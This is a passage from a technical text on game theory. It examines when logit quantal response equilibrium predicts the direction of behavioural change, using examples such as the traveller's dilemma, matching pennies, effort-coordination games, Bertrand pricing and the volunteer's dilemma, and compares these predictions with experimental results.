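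The game is not supermodular, so this is not the success for the theorem that it appears to be. When a player raises a claim from x to x + 1, the change in payoff depends on the opponent's claim. If the opponent claims less than x, the change is 0 because the player is already paying the penalty. If the opponent claims x, the change is −R because the player goes from a tie to paying the penalty. The change is 1 − R if the opponent claims x + 1, and 1 if the opponent claims more than that. As the opponent's claim increases, the player's gain therefore falls from 0 to −R before rising.

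That drop is enough to make the second step of the proof fail. With Capra and co-authors' range of claims, a penalty of 20 and λ = 0.1, a logit player facing an opponent who is certain to claim 80 claims more than 81 with probability 93%. If the opponent is instead certain to claim 81, that probability falls to 68%, so the player becomes less likely to claim more than 81 when the opponent's claim rises.

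In the traveller's dilemma, a player's best response rises with the opponent's claim, because it is to claim one less (or 180, if the opponent claims 180). Games with this property are called games of strategic complementarities, and *Strategic complementarity in games* (2024) surveys what follows from it. Schmutzler uses the property to include the traveller's dilemma in the structural argument. Rising best responses are enough for results about Nash equilibrium but not for the theorem about QRE, because a noisy player's choices depend on the payoffs of all actions and not only on which one is best.

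The logit prediction therefore needs its own argument. Let claims be continuous, and let f be the density and F the cumulative distribution of claims in a symmetric equilibrium. The slope of the expected payoff is

π′(x) = 1 − F(x) − 2Rf(x).

Raising a claim slightly earns more when the opponent's claim is higher, which has probability 1 − F(x). It also risks overtaking the opponent, and then the player pays R instead of receiving it. In the logit model the density is proportional to exp(λπ(x)), so f′/f = λπ′. Now let g(u) be the density at the claim that exceeds a fraction u of all claims. Then

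g′(u) = λ(1 − u) − 2λRg(u).

Wherever the g curves for a low and a high penalty meet, the low-penalty curve has the greater slope, so it can cross the other only once, and only from below. The curves must cross, because the integral of 1/g from 0 to 1 equals the width of the range of claims in both cases. The low penalty therefore makes claims less dense at the bottom of the distribution and denser at the top, which puts every percentile at a higher claim. So claims fall as the penalty rises, at every λ.

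Anderson and colleagues give general proofs of uniqueness and comparative statics for logit equilibria in games where payoffs depend on whose choice is higher. Unlike Schmutzler's proof, theirs use the logit formula.

In *Experiments with the Traveler's Dilemma*, Becchetti, Basu and Stanca changed the two players' penalties separately. Changing only a player's own penalty produced the full effect they found when both changed. Raising only the opponent's penalty does not change the player's own payoffs, so it can affect the player's claim only through what the player expects the opponent to do. This lowered claims when the player's own penalty was low. The results therefore show some sign of feedback, but the player's own incentives account for most of the effect.

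### How much of the evidence the theorem covers

Goeree and Holt's 2001 paper contains ten pairs of treatments in which behaviour changed although standard theory predicted little or no change. By Schmutzler's count, structural arguments predict the correct direction in seven of them. They give no prediction for the other three, where direct and feedback effects do not reinforce each other.

The QRE theorem does not cover all seven games, because only four are supermodular: the Kreps game, a coordination game with an extra option, and two games in which the players move in turn. The traveller's dilemma and an auction game have rising best responses but are not supermodular, and matching pennies needs the separate argument given earlier. Schmutzler also explained the seven results after they were known rather than forecasting them.

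One of the sequential games illustrates the structure in which θ enters only one player's payoffs. Player 1 can end the game, which pays 80 to player 1 and 50 to player 2, or let player 2 choose between (90, 70) and (20, 10 + θ). For θ below 60, player 2 should choose (90, 70), so player 1 should let player 2 choose. When θ was 0, all participants in the role of player 2 planned to choose (90, 70), and 16% of those in the role of player 1 ended the game. When θ was 58, player 2 lost only 2 by choosing the other outcome. A quarter of those in the role of player 2 chose it, and 54% of those in the role of player 1 ended the game. Player 1's payoffs were the same in both treatments, so the increase in how often player 1 ended the game is entirely a feedback effect.

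### Other theories predict the same directions

None of this evidence favours QRE over its main rivals, because they predict the same directions. In level-k reasoning, level-0 players choose at random, and players at each higher level choose the best response to the level below. Schmutzler states in Proposition 2 that in a supermodular game with increasing differences, raising θ also shifts play weakly upwards under level-k reasoning, provided it does not shift level-0 play down. A higher θ makes higher actions more attractive to level-1 players. It does the same for level-2 players, for whom higher actions also become more attractive when level-1 players move up.

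Level-k reasoning also predicts the direction of change in the traveller's dilemma, where neither of Schmutzler's propositions applies. If level-0 players are equally likely to make any claim from 180 to 300, the best claim for level 1 is about 290 when the penalty is 5 and 180 when the penalty is 180. *Three Essays in Behavioural and Experimental Economics* (2022) reports an experiment on this game that varied the penalty and the range of claims and found that people differ in how far they reason.

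Nash equilibrium can also explain the changes, without any noise, if people care about more than their own money. If the altered payoffs still have both properties and the equilibrium is unique, raising θ cannot move it down. In the game where player 1 can end play at once, for example, player 2 might also value being ahead of player 1, at a tenth of the difference between their payoffs. Player 2 would then switch to the second outcome once θ exceeds about 54, so Nash equilibrium predicts no change up to that point and a complete reversal at 58.

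Another model requires players to give every action some minimum probability but otherwise has them choose best responses. Che and colleagues prove that, in a broad class of supermodular games, the model's lowest and highest equilibria rise with the parameter, and that this still holds as the minimum probability shrinks to zero. For the traveller's dilemma, *A Model of Human Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* uses a theory based on cooperation to predict claims of 296 or 297 when the penalty is 5 and 180 when it is 180.

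So if an experimenter runs a supermodular game and finds the predicted direction, the result supports the whole group of theories about equally. A wrong direction would count against all of them. The prediction is more trustworthy because it does not depend on choosing the right theory of behaviour. Schmutzler expects that a clever experiment could produce a wrong direction, and suggests a coordination game in which raising θ makes one of the two equilibria increasingly unequal. People might then avoid that equilibrium because it is unfair, although its money payoffs keep improving.

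### Results for games without complementarity

Many economic games are not supermodular. For example, if every firm's costs fall, each has a reason to produce more, but also a reason to produce less if it expects its rivals to expand. Escobar (2024), in *Comparative statics in strategic form games*, shows that the direction of change is still predictable if the payoff change is large enough. Roughly, each player's gain from a higher action must be larger under the new payoffs than under the old ones, even if the opponents have raised their own actions as far as they can. Then for every Nash equilibrium of the old game, the new game has one that is at least as high. Escobar applies this result to contests for a prize and to firms choosing quantities.

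Escobar's condition can be hard to satisfy. Suppose two firms each produce between 0 and 1 units at a cost of 1 per unit, and the price is 2 minus total output. Each firm produces 1/3 of a unit in Nash equilibrium. The condition requires both firms' unit costs to fall by more than 2/3, but solving the game directly shows that any equal cut raises both firms' output.

Escobar's theorem concerns Nash equilibrium rather than QRE, but the last step of Schmutzler's proof also works with this stronger condition in place of supermodularity. Suppose higher actions gain more under the new payoffs even after the opponent's play has shifted up. If the disturbances keep the same distribution, noisy responses to any play above the old QRE then stay above it, so a unique QRE must move up. The traveller's dilemma fails this condition too, however large the change in the penalty, because raising a claim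 doesn't change the payoff against a lower claim but always incurs the penalty against an equal one.

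## Handling opposing effects and several equilibria

When a game's structure does not guarantee the direction of change, one has to solve the model to find it, and logit QRE may then predict more than one direction. In some games the direction depends on λ. In others, a payoff change moves several equilibria at the same λ in different directions.

### A direction that depends on λ

Take matching pennies with payoffs of 1 and −1. Add t to Row's payoff at (Up, Left) and t to Column's payoff at (Up, Right).

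| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Up | 1 + t, −1 | −1, 1 + t |
| Down | −1, 1 | 1, −1 |

Column's reaction opposes the direct effect on Row, as in the earlier variant where Column pays Row's winnings. The two games lead to the same choices because subtracting t from Column's payoff at (Up, Left) changes Column's incentives in the same way as adding t to it at (Up, Right).

Up's advantage over Down is (4 + t)p − 2, and Left's advantage over Right is 2 − (4 + t)q. A logit QRE solves

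q = Λ(λ[(4 + t)p − 2])

p = Λ(λ[2 − (4 + t)q]).

At t = 0 both probabilities are 1/2 whatever λ is, and each logistic curve has slope λ/4 there. Differentiating at that point gives

dq/dt = λ/8 + λ dp/dt

dp/dt = −λ/8 − λ dq/dt,

and substituting the second equation into the first gives

dq/dt = λ(1 − λ) / [8(1 + λ²)].

So a small bonus makes Up more likely if λ is below 1 and less likely if λ is above 1. The direct effect on Row is λ/8. Column's reaction to the bonus at (Up, Right) lowers the probability of Left by λ/8, and Row's response to that change creates an opposing effect of λ²/8. The opposing effect grows faster as players become more precise because it passes through two noisy responses instead of one. As λ goes to infinity, the derivative approaches −1/8, which is also the derivative of the Nash probability q = 2/(4 + t) at t = 0.

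With t = 1, solving the equations gives the following.

| λ | Up, if Column kept playing Left half the time | Up (q) | Left (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.525 | 0.518 | 0.471 |
| 0.5 | 0.562 | 0.517 | 0.427 |
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.489 | 0.391 |
| 3 | 0.818 | 0.432 | 0.382 |
| limit as λ → ∞ (Nash) | 1.000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |

The rise is small. The probability of Up never exceeds about 52% at any λ, and an experimenter would need several thousand choices to distinguish that from 50%. The fall at high λ is much easier to detect.

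Although the derivative is zero at λ = 1, adding a full unit at λ = 1 lowers the probability of Up to 0.489. The value of λ at which the direction reverses therefore depends on the size of the bonus, and there is an exact formula for it. If Row played Up exactly half the time, Column would play Left with probability Λ(−λt/2). Up is then the better action for Row if this probability exceeds 2/(4 + t), and in that case the equilibrium value of q must be above 1/2. Rearranging, Up becomes more likely than before if

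λ < (2/t) ln(1 + t/2).

The right-hand side is close to 1 for a tiny bonus, 0.81 for t = 1 and 0.40 for t = 8. At λ = 0.6, adding 1 to the two payoffs raises the probability of Up to 0.512, but adding 4 lowers it to 0.489. The stakes matter too, because doubling every payoff has the same effect as doubling λ. At λ = 0.6 and t = 1, doubling all the payoffs lowers the probability of Up from 0.512 to 0.478.

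### Column's response decides the sign

The same calculation works for other regular response functions. Suppose each player's choice depends only on the payoff difference between the two actions. Near indifference, let one more unit of payoff difference raise the probability of the better action by r for Row and by s for Column. Then at t = 0

dq/dt = r(1 − 4s) / [2(1 + 16rs)].

The sign of the change depends only on s, and Row's own steepness affects only its size. Up becomes more likely if Column's probability moves by less than 25 percentage points per unit of payoff, and less likely if it moves by more. In the logit model s is λ/4, so the threshold is λ = 1. With normal disturbances, the direction reverses when the standard deviation of the difference between Column's two disturbances is about 1.6.

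If the players have different values of λ, Column's value determines the direction of the change. A small bonus makes Up more likely when λ is 5 for Row and 0.5 for Column, but less likely when the two values are swapped. The axioms of regular QRE allow any positive s, so they do not determine the direction.

Haile and colleagues warn that a higher prize can lower an action's expected payoff. At t = 1 and λ = 3, Up's expected payoff instead rises from 0 to 0.15, but Row plays Up less because Down's expected payoff rises further, to 0.24. Up's expected payoff does fall if Column's bonus at (Up, Right) is 5 while Row's is still 1. At λ = 1, Column then plays Left only 26% of the time, so Up's expected payoff falls from 0 to −0.21 even though the prize for matching there has doubled. Row plays Up 34% of the time.

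### Several equilibria at the same λ

In the next game, direct and feedback effects reinforce each other, but λ alone may not determine how people play. Two people each choose low effort (0) or high effort (1). Each receives a payoff equal to the lower of the two efforts, minus a cost c, between 0 and 1, if they chose high effort.

| | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0, 0 | 0, −c |
| High | −c, 0 | 1 − c, 1 − c |

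It is a Nash equilibrium for both players to choose low effort, or for both to choose high effort. In a third Nash equilibrium, each player chooses high effort with probability c, which makes the other indifferent between high and low effort. Schmutzler points out that effort in this mixed equilibrium rises with its cost.

High effort pays p − c more than low effort when the opponent chooses it with probability p. In a logit QRE the two players must have the same p, because each responds to a higher probability with a higher one, and the player with the lower p would be facing the opponent with the higher p. So p solves

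p = Λ(λ[p − c]),

and differentiating with respect to c gives

dp/dc = −λp(1 − p) / [1 − λp(1 − p)].

The numerator is always negative, so effort falls with cost when the denominator is positive, which requires λp(1 − p) to be below 1. Since p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, this condition always holds when λ is below 4. When λ is above 4, the denominator can be negative, and effort then rises with cost.

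p = 1/2 is a solution for every λ when c = 1/2. Once λ exceeds 4, the logistic curve is steeper than the 45-degree line at p = 1/2 and crosses that line at two other points, so there are three solutions. The table shows all the solutions at λ = 6 for three costs.

| c | Low branch | Middle branch | High branch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.45 | 0.124 | 0.338 | 0.954 |
| 0.50 | 0.071 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| 0.55 | 0.046 | 0.662 | 0.876 |

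As the cost rises, effort falls on the two outer branches and rises on the middle one, which approaches the mixed Nash equilibrium as λ grows. Schmutzler's theorem does not apply in this range of costs because it assumes a unique QRE.

### Stability and jumps

Suppose the share of people choosing high effort moves gradually towards the logit response to the current share. At λ = 6 and c = 0.45, the response to a share slightly above the middle equilibrium of 0.338 is higher than the share itself, so the share rises until it reaches 0.954. A share slightly below 0.338 falls to 0.124. The middle equilibrium is unstable because the slope of the response curve there, λp(1 − p), is greater than 1. Effort rises with cost under the same condition, so this perverse effect occurs only at an equilibrium that people would move away from.

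Anderson, Goeree and Holt (2004), in *Noisy Directional Learning and the Logit Equilibrium*, prove a more general stability result. In their model, actions are continuous, and players keep adjusting in the direction that raises their expected payoff, with normally distributed errors. If this process settles down, it settles at a logit equilibrium. It always settles down in potential games, where a single function of everyone's actions changes by the same amount as a player's payoff when that player alone changes action. In the effort game, this function is the lowest effort minus the sum of all players' effort costs.

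The proof adds entropy, a measure of randomness, to the expected value of this function, with entropy weighted by 1/λ. Anderson and colleagues show that this sum, called the stochastic potential, never falls as players adjust. A logit equilibrium is locally stable exactly when it is a strict local maximum of the stochastic potential. If there is only one logit equilibrium, play reaches it from any starting point; if there are several, the starting point determines which one play reaches. In the two-action game, the stochastic potential has local maxima on the outer branches and, on the middle branch, a minimum along the line of equal probabilities.

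A stable branch can also disappear. To find where, rewrite the equilibrium condition as

c = p − (1/λ) ln[p/(1 − p)],

which gives the cost that goes with each p, so that one can plot every equilibrium without searching for solutions. At λ = 6 the high branch ends at c = 0.569, where p is 0.79. If the cost rises any further, the only remaining equilibrium has p = 0.04, so effort collapses. Lowering the cost slightly does not restore it. A group on the low branch stays there until c falls to 0.431, where that branch ends and effort jumps from 0.21 to 0.96.

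A rise in cost can only cause a downward jump, so these jumps go in the same direction as the gradual changes. But a comparison between two treatments can give the wrong sign if the groups settle on different branches. At λ = 6, there is a stable logit equilibrium on the low branch where a group with cost c = 0.45 chooses high effort 12% of the time, and another on the high branch where a group with c = 0.55 chooses it 88% of the time.

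### The principal branch

A common way to select one equilibrium is to start at λ = 0, where everyone chooses at random, and follow the solution continuously as λ rises. Economists call this path the principal branch. In the effort game it leads to high effort when c is below 1/2 and to low effort when c is above 1/2. When c is 1/2 it stays at p = 1/2, so beyond λ = 4 it runs along the unstable middle branch.

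For any positive λ, effort on the principal branch falls as the cost rises. At λ = 6 most of that fall happens at c = 1/2, where p drops from 0.93 to 0.07. The high branch still exists just above c = 1/2, so the selection rule causes this drop.

The rule makes behavioural sense if people start by choosing at random. When c is below 1/2, the middle solution is also below 1/2, so the population moves up to the principal branch. When c is above 1/2, the population moves down to that branch. A group with a history of high or low effort may start somewhere else.

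The chapter *Computing Quantal Response Equilibrium* explains how to follow a branch numerically. The algorithm takes a short step along the tangent to the curve of equilibria, then corrects the result until it satisfies the equilibrium equations. It treats λ as one more variable, so it can follow a curve that bends back towards lower λ. The alternative of repeatedly replacing probabilities with the responses to them may never converge, as in the matching pennies game with X = 9.

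According to the chapter, starting from λ = 0 will not find every branch in a stag hunt. Hunting the stag pays 4 if both players do it and 0 otherwise, while the safe action always pays a. The equilibrium equation is p = Λ(λ[4p − a]), which is the effort-game equation with precision 4λ and cost a/4. In the effort game with c = 0.45, for example, the other two equilibria appear together at λ = 5.49, on a curve that does not touch the principal branch. To find such curves, the chapter suggests starting near a Nash equilibrium at a very large λ and tracing back.

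### Why continuous effort removes the problem

With two actions, the game has three logit equilibria for some costs whenever λ exceeds 4. *Minimum-effort coordination games* (Anderson, Goeree and Holt, 2001) proved that it has only one when players choose from a continuous range of efforts. The paper also showed that effort falls as its cost or the number of players rises, although neither change affects the pure Nash equilibria, in which everyone chooses the same effort, at any level. The continuous game also has mixed Nash equilibria in which players randomise between two effort levels, and in each of these a higher cost makes the higher effort more likely.

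The method used for the traveller's dilemma gives a short proof for symmetric equilibria. Let F be the cumulative distribution of effort. With two players, raising effort slightly from e increases the lower of the two efforts only if the opponent's effort is above e, so the slope of expected payoff is 1 − F(e) − c. Let g(u) be the density at the effort that exceeds a fraction u of all efforts. The logit condition becomes

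g′(u) = λ(1 − u − c),

so that

g(u) = g(0) + λ[(1 − c)u − u²/2].

Only g(0) is left to determine. The integral of 1/g from 0 to 1 must equal the width of the range of efforts, and this integral falls as g(0) rises, so only one value of g(0) works. The equilibrium is unique at every λ because the incentive to raise effort depends on a player's rank among the others, not on the level of effort. In the two-action game, the gain from high effort instead depends directly on how many people choose it.

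A higher cost makes g′(u) smaller at every u, so it lowers every percentile of effort, just as a higher penalty lowers claims. With n players, the term 1 − u becomes (1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding players therefore also reduces g′(u), and effort falls with group size.

Uniqueness depends on effort being continuous. If people choose from discrete levels, everyone choosing the same level is a strict Nash equilibrium, whatever the level, because anyone who deviates alone does worse. Each of these equilibria has a logit equilibrium close to it once λ is high enough.

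### What happened in effort experiments

The best-known experiments on this game are in van Huyck, Battalio and Beil's *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure* (1990). Crawford's *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results* (1991) describes the design. Groups of 14 to 16 students chose efforts from 1 to 7. Each student received 60 cents plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own effort. Each therefore earned $1.30 if everyone chose 7 and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. The groups stayed together and normally learned only the lowest effort after each round.

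Within ten rounds, 72% of the students had reached the lowest effort. When the experimenters then removed the cost of effort, 84% chose the highest effort immediately, and 96% had reached it by the fifth round. When they restored the cost, 84% fell to the lowest effort within five rounds. Effort therefore moved in the predicted direction after both changes.

The second collapse happened even though almost everyone was already choosing 7 and everyone choosing 7 was still a Nash equilibrium. A two-action version with 15 players helps explain why. High effort now brings a benefit only if all 14 others choose it too, so the equation is p = Λ(λ[p¹⁴ − c]). At c = 1/2, a high-effort equilibrium exists only if λ is above about 12, compared with 4 for two players. Even when it exists, a starting share of 96% choosing high effort is too low to reach it unless λ is above about 49, because the chance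 that all 14 others choose high effort is only 56%.

In *An experimental study of costly coordination* (2005), Goeree and Holt paired players, who each chose an effort from a continuous range of 110 to 170 cents. Each player received the lower of the two efforts minus c times their own, with c equal to 1/4 in three sessions and 3/4 in three others. Each session had ten students, who were randomly rematched in each of ten rounds. Goeree and Holt note that random matching produced very variable behaviour in the earlier two-player experiments, where c was 1/2. At that cost, a player loses as much by choosing one cent more than their partner as by choosing one cent less.

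First-round efforts were similar at both costs and statistically indistinguishable from a uniform distribution. By the fifth round, efforts clearly differed between the two treatments. Over the last three rounds, effort averaged 159 at the low cost and 126 at the high cost, and every low-cost session had a higher average than every high-cost session. In two further sessions of 20 rounds, effort did not drift towards the ends of the range after about round seven.

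Goeree and Holt estimated a single error parameter of 7.4 cents (λ = 0.135 with payoffs in cents) from the last three rounds of both treatments. They then used it to predict play in new three-player games. In some of these, the payoff depended on the middle effort instead of the lowest.

| Game | Cost | Logit QRE average | Observed average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two players, lowest effort | 1/4 | 154 | 159 |
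| Two players, lowest effort | 3/4 | 126 | 126 |
| Three players, lowest effort | 1/10 | 154 | stuck at the upper limit after round 7 |
| Three players, lowest effort | 1/2 | 129 | close to the prediction |
| Three players, middle effort | 0.1 | 150 | 157 |
| Three players, middle effort | 0.4 | 140 | 136 and 138 |
| Three players, middle effort | 0.6 | 130 | 113 |

The predicted direction of change is right in all three games, and λ was fixed before the three-player data came in. However, the three-player games had only one or two sessions at each cost. The middle-effort game also extends the evidence beyond supermodular games. In that game, a player who raises their effort increases the middle effort only if one of the other two players is above them and the other below, so the gain does not keep rising as the others work harder. But the slope of expected payoff is 2F(1 − F) − c, and the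 argument with g(u) still shows that effort falls with cost at every λ.

The model explains differences between sessions less well. One of the high-cost sessions with two players averaged 112 in the last rounds, while the other two averaged 131 and 135. Play in that session was already more extreme in the first three rounds, and Goeree and Holt suggest that this early play made people pessimistic about their partners. If the logit equilibrium is unique and stable, early play should not have a lasting effect. Past play had an even stronger influence in a 1991 experiment by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil, where payoffs depended on the median effort and on how far a player's own effort was from it. In all twelve sessions, the median stayed where it had been in the first round.

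### Reporting the direction over a range of λ

An analyst can check how far to trust a predicted direction by tracing the equilibria of both games over a range of λ. Tracing from λ = 0 gives the principal branch, and tracing back from each Nash equilibrium at a high λ can reveal others. The analyst then sets aside the unstable equilibria, stating which adjustment process makes them unstable, and compares every remaining equilibrium of the old game with every remaining equilibrium of the new one at each λ. If all the comparisons have the same sign, the direction does not depend on which equilibrium people reach. Otherwise, the analyst reports the direction on the principal branch and states that it depends on choosing that branch.

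For the two-player examples above, the results are as follows.

| Change | Range of λ | Predicted direction |
|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies, t from 0 to 1 | below 0.81 | Up becomes more likely |
| | above 0.81 | Up becomes less likely |
| Effort game, c from 0.45 to 0.55 | below 5.49 | effort falls |
| | above 5.49 | effort falls on the principal branch, but can rise if groups settle on different branches |
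| Effort game, c from 1/4 to 3/4 | below 14.4 | effort falls |
| | above 14.4 | effort falls on the principal branch, but can rise if groups settle on different branches |

The range of λ should cover estimates from similar games, converted to the same payoff units. If Goeree and Holt's players could choose only 110 or 170 cents, their error parameter of 7.4 cents would correspond to λ = 60/7.4, or about 8.1, in the effort game. At that λ, effort is predicted to fall when c rises from 1/4 to 3/4, whichever equilibrium people reach, but the prediction for a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 depends on the equilibrium.

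## Checking whether the answer depends on the logit formula or on a fixed λ

Tracing logit equilibria over a range of λ shows whether a predicted direction depends on the amount of noise. The result still relies on the assumptions that choices follow the logit formula and that λ stays the same when payoffs change. Either assumption can determine the predicted direction. To check whether one does, an analyst can replace it and solve the game again.

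### Payoff differences and payoff ratios

The main alternative to logit is the Luce rule, which many economists call the power-function rule. The probability of action j is

Pⱼ = πⱼ^α / Σₖ πₖ^α,

where the exponent α plays the part of λ. The rule needs positive expected payoffs. Goeree and colleagues derive it by letting the random disturbances multiply payoffs instead of adding to them. Taking logarithms turns the products into sums, so Luce choices are logit choices made on the logarithms of payoffs. Logit players therefore respond to payoff differences and Luce players to payoff ratios.

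The table shows how often a player takes the better of two actions, with λ and α both equal to 1.

| Payoffs | Logit | Luce |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 73% | 67% |
| 11 and 12 (10 added) | 73% | 52% |
| 10 and 20 (multiplied by 10) | almost 100% | 67% |
| 11 and 13 | 88% | 54% |

Adding a positive constant to every payoff makes Luce choices more random but doesn't affect logit choices. If every payoff is instead multiplied by a positive constant, only logit choices change.

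In the last row, the two rules predict opposite changes. When the payoffs go from 1 and 2 to 11 and 13, the difference between them doubles, so logit players choose the better action more often. But the ratio falls from 2 to 1.18, so Luce players choose it less often. Feedback cannot explain this, because there is no opponent. The change also satisfies increasing differences, so Schmutzler's theorem for supermodular games does not extend to the Luce rule.

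Proposition 4 extends to the Luce rule, which satisfies all four axioms of regular QRE when payoffs are positive. Adding 2 to every payoff in matching pennies makes them positive, and with α = 1, raising X from 1 to 9 then increases the probability of Up from 50% to 70%. Adding 12 instead means the probability rises only to 57%. In an experiment, the constant could be a show-up fee, and the analyst has to decide whether people count it as part of their payoffs.

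### More sellers in Bertrand competition

The best-known disagreement between the two rules concerns the number of competitors. Bayer, Dong and Wu (2019), in *The impact of the number of sellers on quantal response equilibrium predictions*, found that adding sellers lowers the average posted price under the Luce rule but can raise it under logit. Wu (2013), in *Essays on Pricing and Learning in Bertrand Markets*, describes the model and simulations in detail.

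In Bertrand competition, n sellers of an identical product each name a price between 0 and v, and the buyer takes the cheapest. Costs are zero. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium every seller charges zero, whatever the number of sellers. If F(p) is the probability that a rival charges p or less, a seller who names p earns on average

π(p) = p[1 − F(p)]ⁿ⁻¹.

For the Luce rule this can be solved exactly. The density of prices is proportional to π(p)^α, so dividing by [1 − F(p)]^((n−1)α) leaves an expression in p alone on one side, and integrating gives

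F(p) = 1 − [1 − (p/v)^(1+α)]^(1/(1−(n−1)α)),

a result that Wu credits to Baye and Morgan. It holds when α is below 1/(n − 1). Another seller makes the outer exponent larger, which raises F at every price between 0 and v. Prices therefore fall in the sense of stochastic dominance.

Wu found no such formula for logit and simulated both rules instead, with whole-number prices from 0 to 100. Sellers began with uniformly random prices and repeatedly responded to the previous round's distribution until it stopped changing. The posted prices in the table are Wu's results for a noise parameter of 0.15. The lowest prices come from separate calculations that treat price as continuous.

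| | Average posted price, 2 sellers | Average posted price, 5 sellers | Average lowest price, 2 sellers | Average lowest price, 5 sellers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luce | 49.2 | 33.6 | 34 | 10 |
| Logit | 37.8 | 42.5 | 26 | 12 |

Wu observed that under logit, extra sellers move probability away from the middle of the price range and towards both ends, because a seller with many rivals hardly ever sells except at a very low price. With two sellers, a price of 50 earns about 12 on average and a price of 80 about 4, so logit sellers choose 50 about three times as often. With five sellers, the two prices earn about 1 and nearly 0, a difference so small that logit sellers choose 50 only about 1.2 times as often as 80. As the number of sellers grows, nearly all prices earn almost nothing, and the distribution of posted prices approaches a uniform one with an average of 50. A Luce seller responds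 to the ratio of the payoffs at 50 and 80, however small both are, and so keeps avoiding 80.

The surprising logit result concerns the prices sellers ask. The buyer pays the lowest of these, which falls steeply under both rules as sellers are added. The two rules therefore predict the same direction of change in an experiment that records transaction prices, but opposite directions in one that records all posted prices.

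Nor does logit always predict higher posted prices. When λ is close to zero, the average posted price differs from 50 by approximately

−5,000λ(n − 2) / [n(n + 1)(n + 2)].

This is zero for two sellers and negative for more. At λ = 0.01, moving from two sellers to five lowers the average from 49.9 to 49.3, where at λ = 0.15 the same move raises it. The size of the noise matters here as well as the formula. (The two parameters of 0.15 do not represent the same amount of noise, because λ depends on the currency unit and α does not.)

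Wu also tried a parameter of 0.4. Under the Luce rule, repeated responses converged with two or three sellers but cycled with more. Under logit, they cycled with two to four sellers and converged with five to ten, and prices again rose with the number of sellers.

The experiments Wu analysed cannot be used to choose between the two rules on this point, because every market had two sellers. In one experiment, 80 sellers met a new random rival in each round and saw everyone's prices afterwards. Their cost was 30 and the highest allowed price was 100. The average price fell from 59.8 in the first round to 40.5 in the fifteenth. An equilibrium with fixed noise cannot explain this decline, and Wu found that QRE fitted poorly. A learning model fitted better with Luce responses than with logit ones, and its estimated exponent α was about 1.5. The Luce formula above does not hold at that value, because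 with two sellers it requires α below 1.

### Larger groups in the volunteer's dilemma

A case where the prediction is much less sensitive to the formula is the volunteer's dilemma. Everyone in a group of n benefits if at least one person volunteers, and volunteering costs c. Let B be the benefit to each person, and let p be the probability that any one person volunteers. The expected gain from volunteering is

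B(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ − c,

since a volunteer makes a difference only when nobody else comes forward. In the symmetric Nash equilibrium this gain is zero. The probability that nobody volunteers is then (c/B)^(n/(n−1)), which rises with n. Each person volunteers less in a larger group, and the fall is big enough to leave the whole group worse protected.

With B = 1, c = 0.25 and λ = 5, logit QRE also predicts less volunteering per person but reverses the prediction for the group.

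| Group size | Each volunteers: Nash | Each volunteers: logit QRE | Nobody volunteers: Nash | Nobody volunteers: logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 64% | 6% | 13% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 12.5% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 29% | 38% | 18% | 9% |
| 10 | 14% | 27% | 21% | 4% |

The gain from volunteering can never fall below −c, so a noisy player volunteers with at least the probability r that corresponds to a loss of c. The chance that nobody volunteers is therefore at most (1 − r)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as the group grows. The argument works for any response function that always gives volunteering a positive probability and stays the same across group sizes, including the Luce rule.

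This argument applies only to large groups, though, and how large depends on λ. At λ = 20, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 9% with two players to 14% with ten, then falls to 13% with twenty. An experiment with groups of two to ten could therefore fit the Nash direction and a precise logit QRE equally well.

*An Explanation of Anomalous Behavior in Models of Political Participation* (Goeree and Holt, 2005) uses a simple graph to derive comparative statics for the volunteer's dilemma and several other two-action games, including voting and candidates' decisions whether to run for office. *An Experimental Examination of the Volunteer's Dilemma* (Goeree, Holt and Smith, 2017) tests the prediction over a range of group sizes. People volunteered less in larger groups, as both Nash equilibrium and quantal response equilibrium predict. But larger groups were more likely to have at least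 one volunteer, which contradicts Nash equilibrium and fits a quantal response model with one noise parameter.

Other data fit less well. *Yes, I’ll do it* reports a large experiment in which people played the volunteer's dilemma once, in groups of 3 to about 100. Volunteering did not consistently rise or fall as groups grew, whereas symmetric logit QRE with a fixed λ predicts a steady fall. A higher cost of volunteering reduced it only in the smallest groups.

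Changing the number of players usually changes their incentives too, and the two effects are hard to separate. Past experiments on markets where firms choose quantities found more collusion when there were fewer firms, and QRE can explain this through incentives alone. In *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, Hanaki and Masiliūnas (2021) adjusted the payoffs to keep the incentives to collude constant and found that the number of firms had no direct effect on average output or profit.

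### Listing an action twice

Under logit, the ratio of two actions' probabilities depends only on the payoffs of those two actions, a property called independence of irrelevant alternatives. Suppose a player has two actions with equal payoffs and chooses each half the time. If the experimenter lists the first one twice, under two names, each of the three entries gets a probability of 1/3, and the first action's total rises to 2/3. Listing an action k times has the same effect on logit choices as adding (ln k)/λ to its payoff. The Luce rule has the same problem with duplicate actions.

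Duplicating an action can reverse a predicted direction. In the matching pennies game where Row gains t at (Up, Left) and Column gains t at (Up, Right), raising t from 0 to 1 at λ = 0.7 increases the probability of Up from 50.0% to 50.7%. If Row has two identical buttons for Up, their combined probability falls from 61.5% to 60.7%. Row plays Up more often with two buttons, so Column's expected bonus from Right is larger and Column moves away from Left more strongly.

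Duplicates can also change which equilibrium the principal branch reaches. *Equilibrium notions and framing effects* (Hilbe, 2011) uses a coordination game in which both players get 90 if both choose Low, 180 if both choose High, and nothing if one chooses Low and the other High. Column also has a safe option that always pays them 40. If Column takes it, Row gets 160 from Low and 0 from High.

Column never takes the safe option in a Nash equilibrium, but listing it twice instead of once makes the principal branch lead to the Low equilibrium instead of the High one. At λ = 0 Column chooses each entry equally often, so a second entry raises the safe option's starting probability from 1/3 to 1/2. Row's advantage from choosing Low then rises from 23 to 58, which is enough to redirect the branch.

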